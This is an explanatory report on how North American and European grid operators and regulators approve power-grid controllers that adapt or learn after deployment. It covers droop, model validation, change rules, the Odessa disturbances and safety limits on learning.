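# How grid operators and regulators approve controllers that keep learning after deployment

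## How a grid controller is approved, and what learning changes

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, and automatic controllers do most of the matching. Each controller measures a quantity such as frequency or voltage, compares it with a target, and adjusts a generator, power converter or switch to reduce the difference. A badly set controller can damage equipment or contribute to a regional blackout, so before connecting one, grid operators want to know how it will behave. They find out from laboratory tests, simulations and on-site trials, and nearly all of that work assumes that the controller will not change afterwards.

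Some newer controllers keep changing after they are deployed. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters in response to measurements while it runs. A controller with online learning updates a whole model from new data while in use, without a separate release. Engineers and regulators have to work out what it means to approve a controller that keeps changing. People who oversee frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face a similar question because developers update those models while the public is using them.

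### What grid controllers do

All the large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) therefore treats each of North America's four main grids as a single large machine whose speed is the frequency, nominally 60 hertz. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the continent's reliability standards.) When supply exceeds demand the machine speeds up, and when a power station fails it slows down. Energy stored in the spinning rotors slows the change for the first few seconds. Then governors, which work much like the cruise control in a car, raise or lower each plant's output in proportion to how far the frequency is from 60 hertz.

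Engineers call the proportion droop. With droop *R*, nominal frequency *f₀* and a deviation Δ*f*, a plant changes its output, as a share of its rating, by

−(Δ*f* / *f₀*) / *R*

A typical droop is 5 percent. *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from the Energy Systems Integration Group, gives the example of a plant that cuts its output by 20 percent when frequency rises to 60.6 hertz, 1 percent above normal. Plants also ignore deviations inside a deadband, typically 17 or 36 millihertz, and engineers can measure larger deviations either from 60 hertz or from the edge of the deadband. For a 100-megawatt plant with the wider deadband, the first method gives a cut of 20 megawatts and the second gives 18.8, so two controllers with the same droop setting can respond differently.

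Governors halt a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz. Control centres do that. Dagle and Schoenwald (2021), in *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*, describe how a computer in each of about 100 balancing areas gathers measurements roughly every four seconds, calculates an "area control error" and sends corrections to selected power plants. Small adjustments for meter error aside, the formula is

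error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where *B*, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, expresses the area's share of the duty to support frequency. In an example from NERC, an area with a *B* of −50 has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, while frequency stands at 60.01 hertz. The error is −10 + 5, or −5 megawatts. The area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though frequency is slightly high.

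Voltage control is more local. The voltage regulator on a conventional generator adjusts the current in the rotor winding. This changes the generator's reactive power, which supports voltage without delivering net energy. In a solar plant, the inverters that convert the panels' direct current to alternating current also adjust reactive power, but electronically. Generators and inverters can also have controls that damp oscillations, which are swings of power between parts of a grid that may grow until lines disconnect.

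Short circuits leave the least time to respond. Most modern protective relays recognise a fault in about 5 milliseconds, and the fastest in 2, according to Dagle and Schoenwald; a circuit breaker then opens. For rarer emergencies, engineers prepare "remedial action schemes". One protects the lines between the Pacific Northwest and California, where the loss of a line at high flow could overload others hundreds of miles to the east. The scheme cuts hydroelectric output in the north and switches off water pumps on the California aqueduct. Meanwhile, a resistor in the Northwest can absorb 1,400 megawatts, usually for half a second, so that the generators there do not speed up too much.

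Figures from these three sources give the following scale:

| Control | Task | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Recognise a short circuit | 2 to 5 milliseconds |
| Fast frequency response | Change power output very quickly after a disturbance | About half a second |
| Primary control (governors and their equivalents) | Stop a fall or rise in frequency | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Secondary control | Return frequency to 60 hertz | 1 to 10 minutes |
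| Tertiary control | Dispatch plants and rebuild reserves | 10 minutes to hours |

People can take part only in the slower control tasks, towards the bottom of the table. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) estimates that instability can develop within seconds, while operators facing an unfamiliar situation may need 15 to 30 minutes to assess it and act.

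### Who approves what

No single body approves a grid controller. In the United States, the top regulator is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, it approves reliability standards drafted by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The wording of these standards is hard to change, and NERC once petitioned FERC just to approve its interpretations of requirements in four existing standards. NERC and six regional entities check whether the owners of power plants and lines comply, but they audit organisations and do not license individual controllers.

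The transmission owner or the grid operator, such as ERCOT in Texas or the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO) in Ontario, gives a plant permission to connect. They set technical requirements for their own networks, ask for models and tests, and can refuse or limit a plant that does not meet the requirements.

Engineering societies supply much of the technical content. In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2800, a voluntary standard for "inverter-based resources", meaning solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics. After FERC's Order 901, NERC adopted parts of it in a mandatory standard, PRC-029, on staying connected through disturbances. According to the institute's power and energy society, IEEE PES (2026), the requirements took effect on 1 October 2026 for plants above 75 megavolt-amperes connected at 100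 kilovolts or more, and they extend to plants above 20 megavolt-amperes at 60 kilovolts or more on 1 January 2027. IEEE (2026) published the companion document on testing, IEEE 2800.2, in June 2026 as a recommended practice. Recommended practices use "should" rather than "shall", so a utility can adopt all, part or none of the document.

Equipment certifiers assess products. For example, KOSTAL, a German manufacturer, has a certificate for a family of inverters under the European connection standard EN 50549-1. Plant controllers can go through the same process. Beckhoff's *Certification* page says certification of its controller software is pending under the German connection rules for medium, high and extra-high voltage.

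### One solar plant, from the laboratory to its first update

A new solar plant in North America might have a few hundred inverters and one plant controller, a computer that measures conditions where the plant meets the grid and sends instructions to the inverters. *IEEE P2800.2 Update for i2X FIRST Post-Commissioning Workshop* (Hoke, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of checks that the IEEE working group had drafted by then for such plants.

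The sequence starts with a type test. A laboratory puts one sample of the inverter through a set of disturbances, and the result covers every identical unit. The plant controller is type tested too. According to the working group's minutes, IEEE (2023), type tests generally serve to validate models, not to show that equipment conforms to IEEE 2800. The laboratory work produces a trustworthy dynamic model, the mathematical description of the plant and its controls that planners use in simulations. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, now wants either test results from the real plant controller wired to a simulated grid or a model built from the controller's actual code, as a participant noted at ESIG's *October 21, 2025 Virtual Meeting* (2025).

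The next step is the connection study. Engineers combine the unit models into a model of the whole plant and simulate faults and voltage dips that they would not stage on a live network. Utilities often ask for this model before the developer has chosen the inverters, so early versions may contain typical values and a good deal of guesswork. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, allows for this by treating conclusions from early studies as tentative and making its approval conditional, as IESO's Phillip Hiusser explained at ESIG's *December 16, 2025 Virtual Meeting* (2025). It gives final approval to connect only after the plant has demonstrated its performance on site.

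That demonstration is called commissioning. Before the equipment ships, the supplier usually rehearses the tests with the real controller and emulated inverters. On site, "cold" commissioning checks communications, meters and clocks before any power flows. "Hot" commissioning then brings the plant up in steps, typically with less than 20 megavolt-amperes connected at first. Staff raise and lower the voltage target to see whether reactive power follows. They cannot change the grid's frequency, so they feed the controller a false frequency reading and watch the output. According to the consultancy PEACE (2025), some of these tests also provide data for validating the model of the whole plant.

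Commissioning tests leave gaps. Zach Hammond and Rishi Maharaj of the developer Engie told ESIG's December meeting that solar plants often have to show a response only to high frequency, and that testers rarely check voltage support at night, when the panels produce nothing. Few tests cover failed hardware or lost communications. Some grid operators review and approve the test plan and the results, while others accept a declaration that testing has taken place.

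During commissioning, IESO gives equal weight to how the plant performs and how well its model matches it. A disturbance in southern Utah, cited in the IEEE working group's minutes, shows why the model matters. The grid lost more than 900 megawatts of generation after a fault that had cleared normally, and the transmission and generator owners lacked adequate data and models for all the plants involved.

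After the plant enters service, its owner monitors how it responds to real events and repeats tests at intervals agreed with the grid operator. According to Matevosyan (2025), in *Periodic Tests and Verification*, the interval restarts if a real disturbance yields enough data to recheck the model and the plant's conformity. Any "substantial" change requires a separate verification, and the transmission owner or operator defines what counts as substantial. Engineers then review the change to decide which steps to repeat, from the design study to the commissioning tests. Even a routine firmware update needs care, because it can return the site's settings to factory defaults.

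### Product, connection and duty

People use "approval" and "certification" for at least three different things along this path, and confusion between them is easy.

A product certificate covers an equipment design, and it helps but cannot establish by itself that a plant meets the grid's rules. Manufacturers said at ESIG's *November 25, 2025 Virtual Meeting* (2025) that many requirements apply where the whole plant connects to the grid, and that long cables, a weak network or interactions between controllers can alter the response there. An inverter maker therefore cannot declare on its own that its product complies.

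Connection approval concerns one plant at one place, and rests on the studies and tests just described.

A plant's owner is responsible for compliance for the life of the plant. CAISO, the California grid operator, leaves each owner to evaluate its own facility against PRC-029 and decide whether it needs changes. NERC's *PRC-030-1* requires owners of plants that have behaved unexpectedly to carry out their corrective action plans and keep evidence such as settings sheets and work orders. Auditors have wide discretion, and an owner who follows every example in NERC's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for the Texas frequency standard may still not comply. NERC's duties start only at commercial operation, and the Engie engineers observed that teams often overlook them during commissioning, which is the last fairly easy chance to correct problems.

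Researchers use "certification" more loosely still. *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (2025) uses it to mean validating the safety of a controller that relieves overloaded lines across a large number of simulated scenarios. Such validation may be excellent evidence, but it is not a permit. A claim that a learning controller has been certified could mean any of these things.

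### How much an approver can know in advance

Controllers change in several ways, and the differences matter because they determine what anyone can examine at the first approval.

Switching between preset gains leaves the least uncertainty. A gain sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Engineers might prepare one set of gains for a strong grid and another for a weak one, with a fixed rule for choosing between them, and a laboratory can then test both sets. This becomes unwieldy as the number of sets grows. Remedial action schemes similarly rely on prepared responses, and Dagle and Schoenwald list the need to match a myriad of responses to an exhaustive set of scenarios as one of the schemes' difficulties.

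An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters over a continuous range. The approver can inspect the controller's structure, the rule for adjustment and perhaps the permitted range, but cannot know which values will be in force at a later date. *Learning to adapt and control for complex power systems*, a project description from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), notes a reason to want such a controller: renewable generation can shift the grid's natural modes of oscillation within minutes or hours. Gains that suited the grid in the morning may suit it less well by the afternoon. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists several related projects at PNNL, including a tool that adapts the settings of remedial action schemes and a framework for tuning controllers online. It also reports that most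 of the AI techniques proposed for power systems had never reached real use.

With periodic retraining, engineers update a model offline and then release the new version. Nobody knows at the first approval what later versions will contain, and retraining can change every weight in a neural network, whereas an adaptive controller might change three or four gains. But each version is a finished file before it goes into service, so someone can test it, compare it with the last one and decline to install it.

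Online learning removes that pause. The controller develops new behaviour on the live system, based on measurements that do not yet exist when the approver signs. Two initially identical units will come to behave differently if they are connected to different feeders and receive different data.

A controller built with machine learning does not necessarily keep learning after it is installed. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) defines reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A developer can run all those trials in a simulator, freeze the result and install a controller that never learns again. For approval purposes, that controller is as fixed as any other, though it may be harder to understand. ERCOT reports two current uses of machine learning, neither of which operates equipment: a tool that forecasts battery charge and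 large flexible loads, and a detector of anomalies in market prices.

### Evidence about a controller that may no longer exist

A plant can differ from its approved documentation even when its controllers don't learn. At ESIG's November meeting, staff of the power company AES described a site where most inverters had the approved settings but one group unexpectedly did not. Other participants said commissioning teams retune plant controllers to cope with communication delays that the study models leave out. A single inverter can have thousands of parameters, and manufacturers hide many of them to protect their designs. Miguel Cova Acosta of the turbine maker Vestas said that even small deviations in controls, parameters or firmware can compromise commissioning.

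AES compares the controller's settings with an approved list of parameters. Its staff load the list, download the settings immediately to check them, and download them again during hot commissioning and plant testing. They also want alarms that sound when a setting changes. The comparison works because each parameter has one right value, and any departure from it is an error or an unreported change.

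A controller that learns in service has no such list. An alarm on changed settings would sound constantly unless its owner switched it off. The type test covers only identical units, and learning makes the units differ. The planners' dynamic model describes the controller as it was when validated, so the error also affects studies of neighbouring plants that rely on the model. A new verification depends on somebody noticing a substantial change, but a controller can change a great deal through steps that are each too small to report. The controller may well have improved, but the grid operator cannot judge that from the evidence on file and has no other easy way to find out.

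North America has no known certification scheme specifically for grid controllers that keep learning. It is less clear whether Europe, Britain, China or Australia has one, though Europe already routinely certifies products and could add such a scheme to its existing system.

There is no settled scheme, but there are four broad views of what to do. Grid operators could approve one fixed version at a time, so that anything the controller learns needs new approval before it is used. They could instead set approved limits on a controller's parameters, actions or effects, and let it learn freely within them. They could also approve the procedure for making changes, including who tests and authorises them, and then accept the versions it produces. Or they could confine learning to advisory systems, which recommend actions and leave a person to decide whether to carry them out.

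## The case for approving one fixed version

Approving one fixed version at a time still allows learning, as long as it happens away from the live equipment. Engineers can retrain a copy of the controller on recorded measurements and submit it as the next version.

### One plant's model in everybody's studies

Planners use the same collection of dynamic models to judge a new wind farm, set the safe flow on a line and design an emergency scheme. If one controller stops behaving like its model, all of those results contain an error, and the people relying on them have no reason to suspect it. According to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025), optimistic models risk outages and under-investment, while pessimistic ones make operation inefficient. Even an improvement in a controller can therefore lead to inefficient operation if planners don't know about it, because their model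 becomes too pessimistic.

Suppose ten 500-megawatt plants each have a droop of 5 percent. Ignoring deadbands, together they should add 167 megawatts when the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz. If their controllers have learned to respond half as strongly, perhaps because that reduces wear, the grid gets 83 megawatts while the simulation still shows 167. Ten copies of the same software, trained on similar data, would probably drift in the same direction, so their errors would add up instead of cancelling.

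Severe faults make the problem worse, because nobody can stage them on site. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) sets out a series of comparisons to use instead. A laboratory first subjects a single inverter to large disturbances and compares its response with that of an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model, which follows the voltage and current waveforms in each phase. Engineers then combine the unit models and the plant controller into an EMT model of the whole plant, and check it against a small staged test or a recorded disturbance. Finally, they simulate severe faults in the EMT model and compare the results with those of a simpler "positive sequence" model, which treats the three phases as balanced and needs little enough computation for studies of a whole grid.

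This chain holds only if the inverter in the laboratory and the inverters in the field have the same controls. Online learning changes the controls in the field, so they no longer match the ones tested, and a small test on site cannot replace the laboratory test. NERC's drafters explain that the response to a large disturbance depends on programmable control and protection functions, so engineers cannot confidently extrapolate it from small tests. A controller could learn from months of ordinary operation and perform better in those conditions, but also come to respond to a nearby short circuit in a way that no one has observed.

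### What the modelling standard counts as a change

NERC's rule for these models is MOD-026-2, which FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved together with two definitions. Model *verification* means checking the model's structure and parameter values against documents on the equipment's design and settings. Model *validation* means comparing simulation results with measurements. A plant's model needs both, since it can have the right settings and still produce inaccurate simulations.

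The August 2025 ballot draft, NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), gives these deadlines:

| Event | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A new plant starts commercial operation | Owner supplies verified and validated models | 365 days |
| A change alters the plant's dynamic response | Owner supplies updated models | 180 days, unless the planner agrees to another date |
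| The planner receives a model | Planner accepts or rejects it | 90 days |
| The planner rejects a model | Owner revises or defends it | 90 days |
| Nothing changes | Owner repeats the checks | 10 years |

Most of this is not yet binding. MOD-026-2 took effect on 1 April 2026, but compliance with its requirement on changes becomes mandatory only on 1 April 2029, according to *MOD-026-2 Updates* (Perez, 2026). Perez is a compliance engineer at Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC standards in Texas. Asked about a generator whose dynamic response changes in November 2026, Perez said that MOD-026-2 sets an April 2029 date for the updated model, although ERCOT's own rules may require it sooner.

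The draft covers any "hardware, software, firmware, control mode, or setting change(s)" that alters the dynamic response. A learned parameter update that makes a plant react differently to a voltage dip, such as a new gain, seems to qualify, whichever of those terms one applies to it. But the duty falls on an owner "making" a change, and an owner could argue that it made none because the controller was operating as designed. If that argument held, the model would have to include the learning rule itself, along with the values learned so far as a starting point for every simulation. The planner would not have those values without fresh data from the plant.

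If every update does count, the deadlines are too long for controllers that change often. A controller that updated itself daily would go through 180 versions before the first new model was due, and the planner could then take another 90 days to review it. The owner could meet every deadline while the planner's model stayed months out of date. The standard allows this lag on the assumption that changes are rare. For controllers that change often, supporters of fixed versions would have each new version checked before it is installed.

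Texas already takes this approach with inverter plants. Owners must request a review before they make a "field adjustment", and ERCOT and the transmission companies decide whether it can go ahead or needs further study. A controller that adjusted itself would bypass that decision. ERCOT also rejects models that drift during a 20-second simulation with no disturbance, as Perez notes, but a controller that learns over weeks would barely change in 20 seconds, so the test could not distinguish it from a fixed one.

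Owners would also lose a convenience if their controllers kept learning. Under the draft, the owner of several equivalent conventional generators at one site, each rated at 350 megavolt-amperes or less, can verify one and give a written explanation for the rest. The generators must have the same components, ratings and settings, and they would no longer meet that condition once each controller had learned from its own measurements.

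### New studies and emergency schemes

Some changes require a new connection study as well as a new model. The relevant standard, FAC-002-4, applies to any "qualified change", a term each regional planning coordinator must define and publish. Earlier versions said "materially modified" without specifying who decided what was material, according to NERC's *Implementation Guidance for FAC-002-4* (2022). NERC expected the new wording to help ensure that studies properly address changes that can affect reliability, according to a summary by the consultancy TRC, *Changes Coming to NERC Facility Interconnection Processes*.

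The guidance is a draft with optional examples, and under those examples the same learning method would get different answers in different machines:

- **Power system stabiliser**, which damps oscillations: any change of settings is an example of a qualified change.
- **Inverter plant:** a change in control settings qualifies if it alters the plant's support for frequency or voltage, or the point at which inverters stop feeding current to the grid.
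- **Governor:** the example is an unplanned and uncharacteristic change in response that should last more than six months.

A governor that retuned itself every week might never meet the last condition, because no single setting would stay in place for six months. After a year, its response could still differ greatly from the one in the original study.

Local definitions also vary. *ERCOT Region FAC-002-4 Qualified Change Definition* (Yan, 2025) refers generator owners to a clause of ERCOT's Planning Guide, and the next version (ERCOT, 2026) keeps that reference. In Australia, the *NER Change Mechanism Fact Sheet* from AEMO, the electricity market operator, explicitly lists setting changes in inverters, governors, voltage controllers and plant controllers as possible cases for rule 5.3.9, the procedure for altering a connected plant.

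Remedial action schemes, which respond automatically to grid emergencies, come under a stricter NERC standard, PRC-012-2. An owner must submit a new or "functionally modified" scheme to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area. Functional modifications include changes to the conditions a scheme monitors or the actions it takes, and changes to its logic that go beyond correcting errors. The coordinator normally has four months to review the scheme, and the owner must resolve any reliability problem found before putting it into service. Planners then re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years.

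A scheme that learned to disconnect a different generator would clearly need a new review. It is harder to say whether a scheme would need one if it learned a slightly different threshold for the same action, and this question would arise immediately with PNNL's tool for adapting the settings of these schemes. Caution is understandable because a scheme that operates when it shouldn't can disconnect power plants or customers.

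These rules share a weakness if applied to learning controllers, because each relies on an identifiable event with a date and a person who knows about it. (CIP-010-5, a NERC cybersecurity standard, also deals with configuration changes, but it sets the procedure for authorising and recording them.) An owner could date every learned update automatically, but someone would still have to decide which updates matter.

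### What a laboratory certificate covers

Approval of smaller equipment depends even more on the assumption that units stay identical. In the United States, solar inverters and batteries on local distribution networks usually carry a certificate under UL 1741, a product standard that draws its grid tests from IEEE 1547.1. A laboratory tests a sample inverter to check that it disconnects at the right voltages and frequencies, stays connected through brief disturbances, adjusts its reactive power as required, and stops energising a section of network that has lost its supply. The manufacturer can then sell thousands of units based on those tests, which a utility could not afford to repeat for each house.

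Whether a learned update disturbs this arrangement depends on what it changes. IEEE 1547 gives many settings a default value and a permitted range, and the utility specifies the value for its network. An algorithm that only moved such a setting within its range would keep the inverter within the settings allowed by the standard, although the laboratory would not have tested what happens while the setting is moving. Under the standard, an algorithm that altered the control code itself would give grounds for verifying the equipment again, because it would change functional software or firmware.

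In Germany, more parts of the plant have certificates, under VDE-AR-N 4110 for medium-voltage connections and VDE-AR-N 4120 for high-voltage connections. Generating units receive unit certificates, plant controllers receive component certificates, and larger plants need a certificate for the whole installation. The certificates typically identify the software version. Accredited certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065, which requires the manufacturer to report changes that may affect conformity so that the certifier can decide whether the certificate is still valid. If a controller learned separately at each site, the manufacturer would have to report changes to a different product for each customer.

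ESIG (2025) reported that the fourth draft of IEEE P2800.2, for large inverter plants, tightened the requirements for laboratory type tests while leaving more flexibility for design studies and commissioning. That makes sense if laboratory tests have to provide the evidence on severe faults that nobody can create on site. It also makes it more important that the plant continues to match the tested sample.

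### Software that changes itself

Engineers in other safety-critical fields have faced the same difficulty. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical process. It assigns those functions a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Before modifying the software, engineers must analyse the impact of the change, return to the earliest affected stage of development and repeat the work from there. At levels 2 to 4, the 2010 edition also recommends against "dynamic reconfiguration" and the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults. Developers who use these techniques anyway have to justify the choice.

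Most governors and plant controllers are not certified to IEC 61508, so the standard's entry on artificial intelligence applies to them only by analogy. That entry also predates most modern machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and the third has no known set of adequate methods. A controller that keeps learning after deployment is hard to place in the first class because the usual evidence describes a finished program. The report contains only guidance, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add requirements.

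Aviation has longer experience with adaptive control, including a fatal accident. The third X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew in the 1960s, had a controller called the MH-96. It raised its own gains until it detected the start of an oscillation, then held them near that point. The plane had flown more than 60 times when, on 15 November 1967, it went into a spin at very high altitude. It came out of the spin, but the controller began to oscillate and failed to reduce its gains as the plane descended into thicker air. The plane broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

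Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky re-examined the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). In their simulations, an adaptive controller designed with later stability theory handled conditions in which the original, the MH-96, failed. Their result counts against a blanket ban on adaptation, since the fault lay in one design. It doesn't help an approver much, though, because the MH-96 also had a good record before it failed in a situation that record didn't cover.

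Regulators of civil aircraft have mostly kept to fixed software. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Stephen Jacklin of NASA found that airlines' aircraft used preset gains for different flight conditions, but that controllers with online learning had not reached commercial service because nobody had settled how to certify them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency still limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models, such as neural networks, whose training had stopped by the time of approval.

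### The Odessa disturbances

If this view is right, a wrong model should cause trouble on the grid even when no controller has learned anything. Two disturbances near Odessa, Texas, test this prediction.

On 9 May 2021 a short circuit occurred at a gas-fired power station in Texas. Protection equipment cleared it normally and no solar plant was disconnected as a result, but solar plants as far as 200 miles away cut their output by a total of 1,112 megawatts. Losses from wind and the gas plant brought the total to 1,340 megawatts, according to the joint report by NERC and Texas RE. On 4 June 2022 a similar fault in the same area led to the loss of 1,711 megawatts of solar output and 844 megawatts from conventional generators. The total of 2,555 megawatts was close to the 2,750-megawatt loss that the Texas grid is planned to withstand. Some of the solar plants were involved in both events.

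The plants' own controls and protection caused the loss of output. Some inverters tripped on brief spikes of current or voltage, others on a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave, and some plant controllers slowed the recovery. The planners' models had not predicted this. According to NERC's rationale for MOD-026-2, positive sequence models could not properly represent most of the causes, and finding them requires detailed electromagnetic transient (EMT) models from the manufacturers. Many of the mechanisms that cut the output were therefore missing from the simulation entirely.

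Records were also poor across the industry. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* reports frequent mismatches between the settings owners declared and those in the equipment, especially for droop, deadbands and staying connected through voltage dips. Many owners did not hold their own model data and had to ask consultants or manufacturers for basic settings. Texas RE (2025) describes widespread evidence of poor model validation and testing, with deficiencies that persisted despite NERC's earlier Level 2 recommendations. NERC eventually issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which covered topics including tracking changes over a plant's life and protecting the integrity of control parameters.

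Odessa is strong evidence that planners need accurate models, but weaker evidence for freezing controllers, because the controllers there were already fixed and their models were still wrong. Someone who favours learning controllers could fairly reply that the approved documents never described the grid as well as the argument assumes, and that a controller that adapts to real conditions might do less harm than a fixed one with bad settings.

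Freezing a controller keeps an accurate model of it from going out of date, although it doesn't make the model accurate in the first place. Once investigators find why a fixed inverter tripped, they can correct its model, change the setting and expect the correction to last. They can also look for the same fault in every plant with the same version. If each inverter had been learning, engineers would first have to reconstruct its parameters at the moment of the fault, and a correction for one inverter might not suit its neighbour.

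### Who would do all the checking?

The obvious objection to approving fixed versions is the amount of work. In its order, FERC counts 1,834 generator owners and 208 transmission planners in the United States. If each owner had just one learning plant and submitted one new version a week, the planners would receive more than 95,000 models a year, or almost two per planner every working day if the work were spread evenly. FERC expects the companion standard on model data to add only 16 hours of paperwork a year for each planner.

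Overloaded reviewers may approve versions without really examining them. Owners may stop reporting changes to avoid the queue, or leave a poor setting in place because replacing it takes months. Compliance is already patchy. Texas RE's account of the Level 3 alert mentions low response rates to requests for data, even after deadlines were extended. Texas RE's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* lists the model standards among the compliance priorities for 2026 because inverter models still fail to match real behaviour.

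One objection is that FERC already lets planners rely on generic models of some older plants, so approximate models of plants with learning controllers should be acceptable too. MOD-026-2 exempts some older plants from supplying an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, argued that this would leave planners unable to assess their systems accurately. NERC replied that without the exemption, owners would have to stress their plants to develop a model, which would be expensive and could endanger the grid, and FERC sided with NERC.

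Supporters of fixed versions can answer that owners decide how many versions there are. An owner could collect what the controller has learned and release it twice a year, which would reduce the load in the example to about 18 submissions per planner. Manufacturers could reduce the work further by training one version centrally and installing it in every unit, so that one set of laboratory tests covered the whole fleet. Software could compare each release with the last and pass only the significant differences to an engineer. ESIG's *November 25 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) recommends better change management for inverter and plant-controller software, which would help even if no controllers learned. The old plants at least do not change, so planners can improve a generic model as recordings accumulate.

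Approving one fixed version at a time works well where the grid changes over seasons or years. A controller that learns from a summer of measurements can probably wait until autumn for its update. The approach works badly for the fast-shifting oscillations that interest PNNL, because the grid would change again before anyone could test and approve the new version. The owner can prepare several versions in advance and switch between them, as aircraft makers do with preset gains, but only for conditions that somebody foresaw.

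## The case for letting a controller learn within approved limits

A controller that must adapt to changes in the grid within a single afternoon cannot wait for approval of each version. The grid operator could instead require a small, trusted component between the controller and the equipment to limit what the controller can do. The limits hold whatever the controller has learned, so the operator examines the component once and can largely ignore the controller.

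Guarding a learning controller with a separate component is attractive because the guard can be much smaller than the controller. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) guarded a neural network with 198,672 adjustable parameters that controlled voltage in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The guard evaluated a polynomial of 41 to 92 terms, depending on the microgrid's layout, and made a few comparisons. Engineers can check a polynomial of that size, and it stays the same when they retrain the network.

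Limits also suit manufacturers. Grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller individually, and manufacturers may refuse to share proprietary control algorithms, as Papalia, Dawson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research*. Enforcing the limits with a component outside the controller avoids both problems. It also leaves fewer versions awaiting review, because learned updates don't need separate approval. Grids already rely on independent safeguards of this kind. For example, a protective relay disconnects a faulty line regardless of what nearby controllers are doing.

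Engineers can restrict the controller's parameters, correct its individual actions, or take control away from it.

### Limits on parameters

The simplest limit is a permitted range for each gain. The controller can set the gain to any value inside the range, and separate code blocks any value outside it.

With approved limits, planners know the range of possible behaviour. The ten plants in the earlier droop example should have supplied 167 megawatts. If learning could change their droop only within 4 to 6 percent, they would supply between 139 and 208 megawatts, and planners could count on 139. That is less precise than a fixed setting, but much safer than relying on a response that might have halved. The operator could also freeze the protection functions that cut solar output at Odessa and let the controller adjust only the slower gains.

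Choosing the range is harder. Suppose a controller measures how far the voltage is from its target and, at each step, makes a correction proportional to the deviation. Then

next deviation = (1 − *b* × *k*) × present deviation

where *k* is the learned gain and *b* is how strongly the voltage responds to a correction. The deviation dies out if 1 − *bk* lies between −1 and 1, which means that *k* must lie between 0 and 2/*b*. If *b* is 0.5, any gain between 0 and 4 works. An operator might approve a range of 0.5 to 3 and feel that it had left a comfortable margin.

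Now a line goes out of service and the grid weakens, so the same correction moves the voltage further. If *b* rises to 1, the safe range shrinks to between 0 and 2. The table gives the number that multiplies the deviation at each step:

| Learned gain *k* | Original grid (*b* = 0.5) | Weakened grid (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −2 |

With a gain of 3, a deviation of 1 percent becomes −2 percent, then 4, then −8. The controller stays within its approved limits throughout, but those limits were safe only for the grid model the operator used to set them.

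Learning can lead a controller to a gain that causes oscillation if the grid weakens. On the original grid, the best gain is 2 because it removes the whole deviation in one step, so a good learning algorithm should settle near that value. On the weakened grid, a gain of 2 turns every deviation into an equal one of the opposite sign, and the voltage swings indefinitely. The controller would then have to learn a better gain while it was causing the oscillation.

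The operator could allow for the weaker grid by lowering the upper limit to 1.5. On the original grid, a gain of 1.5 would leave a quarter of the deviation after one step, while a gain of 2 would leave none. Limits that cover more grid conditions are narrower, so learning can improve the controller less.

Two neighbouring controllers with a gain of 3 would each pass a test on their own. But if both correct the same voltage on the original grid, they act like one controller with a gain of 6, and the deviation doubles at each step.

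An approver also has to consider how quickly the parameters may change. In the voltage example, the controller could pick a new gain at every step, because on the original grid every gain from 0.5 to 3 removes at least a quarter of the deviation. This is no longer guaranteed when a controller manages several quantities. Suppose there are two deviations and two settings. Setting A replaces the first deviation with twice the second and sets the second to zero. Setting B replaces the second deviation with twice the first and sets the first to zero. Either setting alone removes any disturbance within two steps, but alternating between them can quadruple it in the same time. An approver would therefore have to limit how fast the parameters change, or find a single measure of disturbance that shrinks under every permitted setting.

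### Safety filters

A safety filter lets the parameters move and checks each action instead. It uses a safety measure, *h*, which is positive inside the limits, zero at a limit and negative outside. If voltage has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, one choice is

*h* = (*v* − 0.95) × (1.05 − *v*)

When the proposed action would push *h* below a threshold, here zero, the filter substitutes the closest action that would not. In its simplest form, it chooses the action *u* that solves

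minimise (*u* − *u*_proposed)²
subject to *h*(next state) ≥ 0 and *u*_min ≤ *u* ≤ *u*_max

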